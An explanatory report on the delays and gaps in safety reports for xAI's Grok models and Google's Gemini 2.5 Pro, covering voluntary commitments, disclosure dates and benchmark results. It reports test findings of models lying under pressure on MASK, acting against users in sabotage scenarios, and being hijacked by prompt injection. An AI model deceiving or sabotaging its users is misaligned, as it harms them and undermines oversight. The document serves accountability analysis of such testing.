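# Why well-funded AI developers release models without safety reports or tests they could afford

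## What is a safety report, and who promised to publish one?

A safety report is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer describes what its model can do, which dangers it tested for, and which safeguards it added. Companies that spend billions of dollars building models have released some of their best ones without a safety report, though a report costs little compared with training. The two best-known cases are Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that July.

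### From the model card to the system card

The format is older than the chatbots it now describes. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a "short (one to two page)" record called a model card. Eight of the nine authors listed Google addresses. They worried about systems such as face detectors that failed on darker-skinned women, a fault discovered only after the systems were in use. Their card therefore listed who built the model and for what purpose, which data the developer tested it on, and how well it performed for people of different ages, sexes and skin types. They wrote sample cards for a smile detector and a toxic comment filter. The template had no heading for weapons or hacking, which were hardly relevant to a smile detector.

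Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose language model, covers the model's skills in coding and office work, the strength of its safeguards, its effect on users' wellbeing, its honesty, its behavior when working on its own, and its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that other companies publish similar documents as "model cards" or "safety cards". Developers use these names loosely, and all of these documents count as safety reports.

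Model cards also have no standard table of contents, so a reader who knows that a card exists still knows little about what it covers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five leading models and found that each company emphasized different topics. OpenAI gave the most space to safety evaluations, including attacks on the model by outside testers. Meta focused on its model's environmental footprint, among other things, and xAI on which requests its model refuses. Across those five and 100 more cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the paper counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone.

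### Testing, writing up, publishing, acting

A safety report is one part of a longer process in which a developer runs a test, writes up the result, publishes the write-up, and acts on what it found. The developer can stop after any of these steps, or act on a result without publishing it. People who complain about a missing report often don't distinguish between these steps.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a malicious user could do with a model. A typical example is the Virology Capabilities Test. Virology experts developed and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and failed experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model called Beam, uses only the 107 questions that need no images. Human experts answered 21.1% of those correctly. A model that scores higher may be able to give an attacker help that would otherwise have to come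 from a trained virologist. However, the test measures knowledge, and Beam's developers acknowledge that a high score does not show that anyone could carry out an attack from start to finish.

Other tests measure how the model responds to harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes a safeguard test in which the company sent its model requests that break Anthropic's usage rules and counted the harmless replies. Claude Opus 4.1 replied harmlessly 98.76% of the time, compared with 97.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4, so the failure rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. Anthropic also tests innocent requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

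A sound test can be useless to outsiders if it is poorly reported. If a developer announced only that its model scored 40% on the virology questions, readers would take that for a failing grade unless they knew it was nearly double the experts' score. McCaslin and colleagues drew up a checklist to prevent this for chemical and biological tests. A report should state, among other things, the number of questions, how human experts did, which version of the model the developer tested, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. It should also state whether safeguards were on during the test, since a model that declines to answer gets a low score whatever it knows. The checklist covers only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by describing a poor test in full detail.

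A developer can publish a safety report without disclosing every detail. Some details of a weapons test could help the people it is meant to guard against. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a case in which a company acted on its test results. Anthropic ran tests on biological weapons, including trials of how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire them. It could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require stricter protection under its safety framework, which is its published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds. It therefore released the model with that protection, although nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

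### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the sixth commitment listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, limitations that affect how people should use the model, a discussion of societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

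xAI did not sign. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list sixteen signatories, the last of which, Apple, joined in July 2024, and xAI is not among them.

How much Google promised depends on a few words. The July text covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it names GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models a new one must surpass. Taken literally, this text requires no report for a model that only matches its rivals. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", as Wang and colleagues record. Under that version, a company's new flagship counts even if a competitor has a better model. Neither version explains how to judge "overall" power, though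 a model may lead in mathematics and trail in programming. Neither defines "significant" either. A new flagship surely qualifies, but the text doesn't make clear whether a preview or a mid-year update does.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope. Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

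The commitment is looser about what a company must reveal. Companies should report tests for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company judges for itself what is responsible. There is a good reason for the exception, the same one that leads McCaslin and colleagues to allow omissions. But a company could also use the exception to withhold results it disliked, and an outsider couldn't tell which reason it had.

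The sixth commitment sets no deadline for publishing a report. A critic can fairly argue that one is due at launch, because the preamble says companies have a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public" and counts publishing the results as part of that duty. The sixth commitment also does not cover the last of the four steps. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how the results of adversarial testing would affect a decision to release.

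There is some evidence that the vague wording matters in practice. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two of them independently graded all sixteen companies. They agreed on 363 of 480 grades (75.6%) and name the ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. If two researchers with a shared rubric disagree on one grade in four, a company can easily find a reading that suits it. The White House also set up no mechanism to monitor compliance. The commitments outlasted the Biden administration, at least on paper. Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody revoked the commitments, which the companies meant to keep until regulation covered the same ground.

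### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

xAI's promise dates from the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 it and Google were among sixteen companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government, which announced them together with South Korea. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, contains two passages that bear on safety reports.

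In the first part of the Seoul text, the companies affirm a list of "current best practices". One is to report publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, in the same words as the White House's sixth commitment. xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments, accepted this general commitment in Seoul. But the Seoul text omits the White House sentence on what a report should include, so it does not explicitly require companies to publish safety evaluations for each model.

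The second passage, paragraph VII, fills part of that gap. It calls for "public transparency on the implementation" of the preceding paragraphs, which oblige a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to check whether the model has crossed thresholds of intolerable risk. Companies may withhold information that would raise risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) interprets this to mean that a company must weigh the commercial sensitivity of each item against the public's interest in it, and that sensitivity alone doesn't justify withholding it. That interpretation seems right, but the companies do the weighing themselves and don't have to explain it to the public. They should still share what they withhold with "trusted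 actors" such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

The Seoul text is stricter in scope than the July 2023 one. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company that only catches up with the leaders is still bound. Its only firm deadline was for safety frameworks, which each company had to publish by the next summit, in France. A framework sets out how a company intends to deal with severe risks in general, whereas a system card records what it found in one particular model, so a company can produce a framework without ever producing a system card.

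It is hard to find a reading of these paragraphs that allows a company to release a leading model and publish nothing about its risk assessment. It is much less clear how late or how thin a report must be to break the promise, and nobody has the job of deciding. In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark was asked how the British government would make signatories honour the commitments. She answered that it expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was in discussion with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Legal duties to report, backed by penalties, took effect only later.

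### The claim about cost

A restaurant with twenty tables and one overworked cook wants to serve more dinners. Guests already wait an hour for their food, so a second cook would help but more tables would not. The shortage of cooks is the restaurant's binding constraint, which means it is the only obstacle whose removal would change the outcome. The binding constraint can change, because once the restaurant has hired three more cooks, it may well run out of tables.

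When a developer releases a model without a safety report, we can likewise ask whether it would have published one if someone else had paid for the tests and the writing. If so, cost was what stopped it. If the developer would still have published nothing, perhaps because it wanted the model out that week or feared what readers would make of the results, a subsidy would be wasted.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are the main examples in an argument that price cannot be what stopped their developers from taking the cheapest safety steps, because those developers are among the best able to pay. The broader claim is that cost rarely keeps developers from taking safety measures.

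"Price" here has to mean the direct cost of running the tests and writing the report, in money, staff time and computing. If it also included sales lost to a later launch, or lawsuits that a frank report might invite, almost any motive for not publishing would count as a cost and the claim would have no content.

The claim also holds only if the skipped steps are cheap, and the sources differ on whether they are. Belfield expects documentation to take "a small fraction of the cost and duration of a frontier training run", mainly because companies already hold the information. He bases this on how companies work, not on measured figures, and is discussing facts a company could share before training begins. Mamirov and colleagues call full documentation "resource-intensive" because it takes dedicated teams to run safety evaluations and keep track of data and versions. How much a developer saves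 depends on which step it skipped, since withholding a finished report saves almost nothing, while never running the tests saves whatever they would have cost.

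## What did xAI publish about Grok 4 and its later models, and when?

### Six weeks without a card

xAI presented Grok 4 in a livestream late on Wednesday, 9 July 2025. Elon Musk and several researchers showed the model solving an advanced mathematics problem and picking the likeliest winner of the next World Series, as Axios reported in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Subscribers paid $30 a month to use it. Other companies could build it into their own software through xAI's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article that lists these prices, notes that xAI had not yet published a model card.

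Eight days after Grok 4's launch, xAI still had not published a safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the omission with Musk's long record of warning that AI is dangerous. Safety researchers at rival companies, including Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, also complained publicly. They may have had some interest in embarrassing xAI, but anyone could check that the report was missing. People disagreed about whether xAI had tested the model before launch and kept the results to itself, which was harder to check.

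xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the line "Last updated: August 20, 2025", which is 42 days after the launch. The wording leaves open that xAI had posted an earlier version. Two details suggest otherwise. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) links to the Grok 4 card at an address that contains the date 2025-08-20, and the company printed the same "last updated" line on its next two cards, so the phrase looks like part of a template. Neither detail is proof, since a company can rename a file when it revises it. Nolan's article rules out a lag of less than eight days, and 42 days is the best estimate.

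### What the card contained

The card is seven pages long, not counting references. In it, xAI reports tests of whether Grok 4 refuses harmful requests, whether it has tendencies that would make it hard to control, and how much it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer.

For the refusal test, xAI sent Grok 4 thousands of requests for help with serious crimes. Some included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the requests.

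The main test of Grok 4's tendencies was MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation where a lie would be useful, then asks about the same fact more than once in a neutral setting. If the neutral answers are consistent and the first answer contradicts them, the tester counts a lie. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions. The other 57% includes questions on which it had no consistent belief to contradict, so it was not necessarily honest on all of them.

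On the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the web app. xAI reports that human experts scored 22.1%. Grok 4 also beat experts at finding mistakes in written laboratory procedures, scoring 47% through the API against their 38.4%.

CyBench consists of 40 hacking exercises in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Grok 4 solved 43% of them, or about 17, without hints. xAI concluded that the model was still a weaker hacker than a human professional, citing tests by an unnamed third party whose results it did not publish.

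xAI ran no tests of radiological or nuclear capabilities. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information, so models are unlikely to have learned it, and that they also monitor the raw materials closely. That is a reasonable argument for putting these risks behind biology, but nobody outside the company can check it against a result.

The card does fairly well on the checklist that McCaslin and colleagues drew up for biological tests. xAI reports how human experts did, separates the two versions of the product, and explains that it removed the safeguards before measuring what the model knew. It does not give the number of virology questions or a score at which it would have considered the model too dangerous to sell without stronger protection.

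### A virology score for a model already on sale

xAI itself calls Grok 4's biology skills the area of highest concern. The web app, which ordinary subscribers used, scored higher than the API, at about three times the experts' rate. xAI doesn't explain the gap. A likely reason is that the app could search the web, since in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), about a model for programmers, the company expects search to raise scores of this kind.

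Such a score may not prove that a user could make a dangerous virus, but it means that for six weeks before the public learned of it, anyone with a subscription could consult a model that outperformed virologists on laboratory troubleshooting. If xAI had published the score before the launch, biosecurity experts could have asked for stronger safeguards before people began using the model. Safeguards added after the launch apply only to later requests, so they cannot undo help the model has already given.

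The model card does not show whether Grok 4's safeguards were in place on 9 July. xAI says it has deployed filters against biological and chemical weapons requests on all its products, but not when it did so. It also gives no start date for the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. xAI credits this prompt with much of Grok 4's success at refusing harmful requests and describes it as in place "as of this writing". The near-perfect refusal scores therefore apply to the product in August, and the July version may have been just as safe or much less safe.

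The Grok 4 card also contains no measurement of how well the filters worked. xAI first published such a measurement in November 2025, for a filter it called new and more robust. That filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and 20% of requests that included a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the system's instructions. If the newer filter was better, Grok 4's filter probably missed more.

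In the same November card, xAI disclosed an error in its earlier reports. It had described the refusal test as covering six languages, but because of a wrong setting it had scored only the English prompts. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of harmful requests, compared with zero in earlier cards. The models differ too, so the error may not explain the whole increase. Still, Grok 4's published refusal scores did not cover Arabic or Chinese.

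### The 50% threshold

The Grok 4 card follows xAI's Risk Management Framework, the company's safety framework at the time. In that framework, xAI required a model's dishonesty rate on MASK to be below 50% before release. Grok 4 met this condition with a rate of 43%.

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger of losing control of an AI system, and that benchmarks run before release offer poor protection against that danger. The first objection seems largely right. A model could answer every MASK question truthfully and still take harmful, unauthorized actions when operating a computer. The score also changes easily with instructions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), on a cheaper and faster version of Grok 4, reports that a three-sentence instruction to be truthful cut the dishonesty rate from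 47% to 21%. If a few sentences can do that, the test measures how the model responds to its instructions at least as much as any lasting disposition to deceive.

The threshold is also lenient, since a model that lied on 499 of the 1,000 questions would pass. But because it is a number, outsiders can tell when a company has missed it.

The Grok Code Fast 1 card is dated 26 August 2025, six days after the Grok 4 card, and gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that its safety training teaches the model to answer any request that doesn't clearly aim at a prohibited activity, which may have made it more likely to lie when asked. xAI also presented the score as little cause for concern, because the model is meant for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The card mentions neither the 50% threshold nor an exception to it.

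The second comment has some merit, because many MASK questions have little to do with programming. But xAI says in the same card that it ran the safety tests because customers can use the model as a general chatbot. Honesty also matters in a coding tool, since a programmer needs to know whether the model has made the repair it reports. The company later built a test for this. In July 2026, SpaceXAI's revised *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 reported that 84% of the model's claims about its own work were fully true.

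The written conclusions in the Grok Code Fast 1 card don't always match the results beside them. One example is AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can hijack a model that is using software tools, for instance to make it send out private data. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 26.9% against Grok Code Fast 1. xAI still reports that it observed "robustness to prompt injections", in a sentence nearly identical to one in the Grok 4 card. xAI seems to have reused the old text without checking it against the new results.

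Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the threshold in one of its two modes. It lied on 47% of the questions when it reasoned before answering and on 63% when it didn't. The three-sentence instruction would have lowered the second figure to 54%, still above the threshold. xAI had not included any such instruction in the deployed system prompt, and advised developers who cared about truthfulness to add one themselves. xAI contradicts this earlier in the same card, where it says it had implemented the measure in Grok 4 Fast.

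This omission is more relevant to cost than the missing Grok 4 card. xAI had written the instruction, tested it and found that it worked. Adding it to the product would have taken almost no money or time. There may have been a good reason to leave it out, though xAI doesn't mention one. An instruction to correct falsehoods could spoil role-play or other uses in which a customer wants the model to say something untrue.

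### Release dates and card dates

As far as the dates can be established, the gaps became shorter after Grok 4. According to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026), SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. The company now trades as SpaceXAI. The table gives the earliest date each model was demonstrably public and the date the company printed on the model's card.

| Model | Public availability | Date on card | Reporting lag |
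|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 ("last updated") | 42 days |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | not stated in the card | 26 August 2025 ("last updated") | not established |
| Grok 4 Fast | by 20 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 ("last updated") | probably short |
| Grok 4.1 | by 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | not established |
| Grok 4.20 | by 7 April 2026; beta reportedly in February | 7 April 2026 | 38 to 65 days, if the February beta counts |
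| Grok 4.3 | by 27 May 2026 | not established | not established |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 days |

Willison (2025) was trying Grok 4 Fast on 20 September, one day after the date on its card, which suggests that xAI released the model and its card close together. Grok 4.1 was already in the company's web and mobile apps when xAI wrote the model's card, so the card could have come out on launch day or later.

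Grok 4.20 may be the worst case after Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, says the model is already available to the public in xAI's apps but doesn't say since when. By most accounts, a beta version opened in February. If that is correct, people used the model for five to nine weeks before xAI published a safety report. Even if the beta was a trial and the real release came later, that distinction matters little for safety if ordinary customers could already use the model.

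The only firm date for Grok 4.3 comes from Google Cloud's product page *Grok 4.3*, which lists the model as a preview released on 27 May 2026. Google's customers got the model then, but xAI may have offered it earlier. The page's "model card" link leads to Google's own catalogue of models, so it doesn't show that xAI published a safety report.

The trade press reported that both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 came out without a model card. For Grok 4.5 this was true at first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered the launch on 8 July, and Park, who dates it to 9 July, noted the lack of safety documentation. The first version of SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 is dated 14 July, five or six days after the launch. The company put the model on the European market the same day, according to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which it prepared for the EU. Perhaps xAI timed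 the card for the European launch rather than the American one.

The report that Grok 4.6 had no card is much weaker. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) described it as the second release in a row without a card and wrote of a "continued absence" of documentation, but by then the Grok 4.5 card was four weeks old, going by its date. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 is dated 12 August, the release date given in SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) as updated for the new model. Forkast may have finished the article a few hours before the card went up. Nobody outside the company can confirm the hour, and all the card dates are the company's own, but the card most likely came out on the day of the release.

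A shortage of money does not seem to explain any of these lags. Forkast reports that by August 2026 SpaceXAI was renting computing capacity to Google for $920 million a month and to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month.

### How the content changed

A shorter lag is less useful if the report also becomes less informative. xAI's cards became more informative in some ways and less in others. The next table shows four results across seven cards. AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks, such as fraud, using software tools. Lower is safer in every column, including virology, where a higher score means the model knows more that could be misused.

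| Model | MASK dishonesty | Virology test | AgentHarm, tasks not refused | AgentDojo, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 60% (API), 71% (web) | 14% | 2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 28.7% | 17% | 26.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast (with / without reasoning) | 47% / 63% | 54.5% (with reasoning) | 8% / 10% | 0% / 3% |
| Grok 4.1 (with / without reasoning) | 49% / 46% | 61% (with reasoning) | 14% / 4% | 5% / 1% |
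| Grok 4.20 | 27% (modified test) | 54% | 30% | 33% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% (regraded test) | 65.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% (regraded test) | 67.4% | not reported | not reported |

The Grok 4.20 card is in some respects the fullest of these cards. xAI added an audit in which one AI system puts the model into elaborate scenarios to test for misbehavior. In the sabotage scenarios, Grok 4.20 acted against its user 14% of the time, down from 23% for Grok 4. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version to test, but did not publish their names or findings. It also reported that the model failed to refuse 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm and that a third of the hijacking attempts in AgentDojo succeeded.

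The Grok 4.5 card, published three months later, omits both tests and the sabotage audit. The omissions could be innocent, since companies often replace old benchmarks with harder ones, and SpaceXAI reports new tests of jailbreaks and hacking. But the company was selling Grok 4.5 mainly as an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself with access to files and tools. Resistance to hijacking matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, and xAI's last published result on it was poor.

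In April, SpaceXAI introduced the Grok 4.20 card as an assessment of the model's "safety profile", but it says the "primary purpose" of the Grok 4.5 card is to detail the model's capabilities, strengths and limitations so that readers know where it is most useful. The results begin with ten coding tests, followed by office work, AI research and web search. The safety sections start on page 14 of 22. The card has become more like a product brochure, but it is still a safety report because it covers hacking, biology, jailbreaks, child safety, self-harm and honesty.

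Trends are hard to follow across these cards. For example, dishonesty appears to fall from 43% for Grok 4 to under 1% for Grok 4.5, but the company changed the test twice. For Grok 4.20, it used a modified version of MASK and compared the result with Grok 4's score on what appears to be the original. For Grok 4.5, it stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role, which is sensible because role-play isn't lying. However, SpaceXAI didn't publish Grok 4's score under the new grading, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the grading change. It also reclassified the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", although the August 2025 framework had made the same test a condition of release.

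The biology section left out figures that readers need to interpret Grok 4.5's score. In the Grok 4 card, xAI had compared the model's 60% with the experts' 22.1% and called the performance superhuman. SpaceXAI described Grok 4.5's 65.5% as "solid but sub-threshold" knowledge, without giving the experts' score or the threshold. The two models' scores may not be strictly comparable, because xAI used only the text questions for Grok 4 and describes the later test as including images.

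SpaceXAI also changed its account of how it ran the biology tests. In the first version of the card, it said it had scored one of them, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, with the safeguards on. In the version of 20 July, it said it had run all the biology tests with the safeguards off unless otherwise noted. The scores are the same in both versions, so one description must be wrong. The difference matters because safeguards can hide what a model knows. SpaceXAI also corrected a chart of hacking ability. The first version had put Grok 4.5 at the top and given Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of zero because it refused the tasks. SpaceXAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, taken from Anthropic's own card, and added two stronger models, which moved Grok 4.5 to third place.

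The Grok 4.6 card is better in this respect. It compares most safety results with those of Grok 4.5, including several that got worse. For example, the share of self-harm conversations the model handled badly rose from 0.50% to 0.84%. SpaceXAI revised the card on 17 August, five days after the release, and listed the changes. These included corrected results for self-harm, MASK and the company's own hacking test, but SpaceXAI did not list the figures they replaced. In the card, the company again claims that the model's dangerous knowledge is below the thresholds in its safety framework, and again leaves out the numbers.

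The company's description of its safeguards has become less definite. In August 2025 xAI said it had filters against biological and chemical weapons requests on "all product surfaces". Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with such filters, and Grok 4.6 has them "on some deployment surfaces". SpaceXAI may have changed only the wording, but a customer can't tell from the card which products have the filters. Forkast was probably wrong to say that Grok 4.6 had no card. It had more reason to complain that companies building autonomous agents lacked the safety information they needed, because the card gives no figure for how often a malicious web page or file could hijack the model.

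## What did Google publish about its Gemini models, and when?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled "Experimental" and without a safety report. In the announcement, Google praised the model's benchmark scores but did not use the word "safety", as the newsletter Transformer pointed out that week. Google published the model's safety information in instalments over the next three months.

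### From the launch to the full report

On 16 April Google posted a short model card. TIME reports that on 28 April Google updated it with a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations, including tests of hacking ability. Google released an improved version of the model on 6 May and revised the card again three days later. It released the final version of the model on 17 June, according to Roboflow, a company that offers access to AI models.

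Google had promised a technical report on the whole Gemini 2.5 series once the models were generally available. The report was out by 27 June, because the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025), updated that day, refers readers to it. One copy of the report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 7 July, so Google probably posted it in more than one place.

| Document | Date | Days after 25 March |
|---|---|---|
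| First model card | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Card with details of dangerous-capability tests | 28 April 2025 | 34 |
| Card revised for the 6 May version | 9 May 2025 | 45 |
| Technical report on the 2.5 series | by 27 June 2025 | 94 at most |
| Card for the final version, as updated | 27 June 2025 | 94 |

Google's reporting lag is 22 days, because even a short model card counts as a safety report. But Google took 34 days to publish information on whether the model could help with a cyberattack. xAI took 42 days to report on Grok 4 and published its virology and hacking scores at the same time, so Google was only about a week faster in reporting on dangerous capabilities.

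The May update is the clearest sign that Google was short of time. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) wrote for Google that the company was releasing the new version "a couple of weeks early" so that developers could have it sooner. Google published the revised card three days later. If it had kept to its original schedule, it could have published the card before the model, with the same staff and tests.

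### What the April card left out

The 16 April version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has seven numbered pages. Google describes the training data and computer chips in general terms and spends most of a page comparing the model's scores in mathematics, programming and other skills with those of rival models. The safety results are in a five-row table.

Those five results are hard to use because Google gives each one only as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model. For example, it reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the company's content rules for text 3.6 percentage points less often, but not how often either model broke them. The new model would break the rules 0.4% of the time if the older one broke them 4% of the time, but 36.4% of the time if the older one broke them 40% of the time.

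The figures also changed within a month. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports a 7.0-point improvement on text for the same March model, twice the earlier figure, and a 0.8-point improvement on image prompts, down from 4.2. Google explained that it had improved its tests and that the new results were not comparable with the old ones. That is a fair reason to change the figures, but it means readers can learn little from the April table.

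In the 16 April version, Google published no results from human red-teaming, in which people try to get a model to misbehave, or from dangerous-capability evaluations. It said the model's main safety limitations were that it refused too many harmless requests and sounded "preachy" when it did.

A copy of the card dated 16 April lists evaluations under Google's own Frontier Safety Framework among the kinds of test Google ran. Some critics complained that the card did not mention the framework. They seem to have been wrong, though Google may have added the line after first posting the card. The better complaint is that Google gave no results from those evaluations until 28 April.

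Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager" and saw in it a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he suspected Google had released the model before finishing its tests, and perhaps still hadn't finished them. He also said Google might have the results and be holding them back until it released the model to all its users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

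The later versions of the card show how much was missing. In them, Google compares the model with its "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without added protection. It also sets alert thresholds well below those levels. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests won't reach the critical level.

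Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it passed the alert threshold for one kind of help with cyberattacks. A model reaches the critical level for that kind of help if it could cut the cost of a major attack to a tenth or less. On a new set of hacking exercises, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within the next few months, and said it was speeding up work on its safeguards.

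This information is useful to people who defend computer networks, and it is much more serious than a preachy tone. The public had been using the model for at least a month when Google disclosed it.

The expanded card also has gaps. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google reports only its internal tests. It had no open-ended internal test for chemical weapons and relied on outside testers to cover them, but did not publish their findings. Google does define each critical level, describe the tests and explain why it thinks the model does not reach that level, which is more than xAI did with the thresholds it mentioned for Grok 4.5.

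### The "experimental" label

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the missing card to the news site TechCrunch on 3 April. According to TIME, she said that Google had already run safety tests but considered the model an experimental release. Such releases were meant to let people try a model in a limited way so that Google could collect their feedback and improve it. Google would publish a card at the production launch.

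In principle this makes sense. A safety report describes one version of a model, so a company that expects to change the model within weeks may have to redo much of the work. If only a few hundred testers have access, the public also loses little by waiting for the report.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had many more users than that. TIME reported that days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users and announced on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap". Kahn and Nolan described narrower access in mid-April, through Google AI Studio and Google Labs, with an offer to American college students. TIME's account is probably more reliable because it quotes Google's announcement.

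Google also hadn't improved the model by the time it published the card. The April card uses the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but its benchmark scores come from the version of 25 March. Google confirmed in a footnote to the May card that the model it had earlier called "Preview" was "Experimental (03-25)", which people had already been using for three weeks when the April card came out. If Google had the test results before launch, as Doshi said, it could have published much the same seven pages in March.

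Google published a model card sooner than her explanation required. The card came out about two months before the production launch, which was 84 days after the first release.

The White House commitments cover "significant" public releases, with no exception for experimental models. A small trial might not count as significant, but a free release of Google's best model to hundreds of millions of people does. Google has a slightly stronger argument under the Seoul commitments, which require a company to assess a model's risks before "deploying" it, because it could say that deployment begins with the production launch. On that reading, a company could avoid its duties indefinitely by continuing to call a model experimental.

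Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", according to a note at the bottom of Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of its safety documents. The list has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, but some of the model's test results appeared later as points of comparison in the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### One full report per family

In the April card, Google also said that it would publish a detailed technical report "once per model family's release", after the 2.5 series became generally available. Under this policy, the fullest report always comes after the public has the model. The policy doesn't fit the White House text well, since that text calls for reports on new "model public releases" and doesn't mention families.

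Google has a reasonable case for not repeating every test for every update. The March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar hacking skills. The May version solved 13 of the 28 medium exercises, the March version solved 11, and both solved the same number of hard ones. Google reran some of the hacking tests because the March version had passed the alert threshold, and it relied on the March results for the other risks. This seems a sensible use of testers' time because it focuses on the risk with the smallest safety margin.

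But versions of one model can behave quite differently, and Bankston worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for models it had adapted for coding or cybersecurity. The Grok cards support his concern, since a report on Grok 4 alone would not have shown how much more often Grok 4 Fast lied when it answered without reasoning first.

The policy can also leave the strongest version of a model out of the technical report. Google published the first edition of its report on the Gemini 2.5 series by late June 2025, too early to cover the release of Deep Think, a mode that lets Gemini 2.5 consider several hypotheses before it answers. The model card for Deep Think is dated 1 August. Google said that Deep Think was "defining the frontier", so it was the version that most needed a full report.

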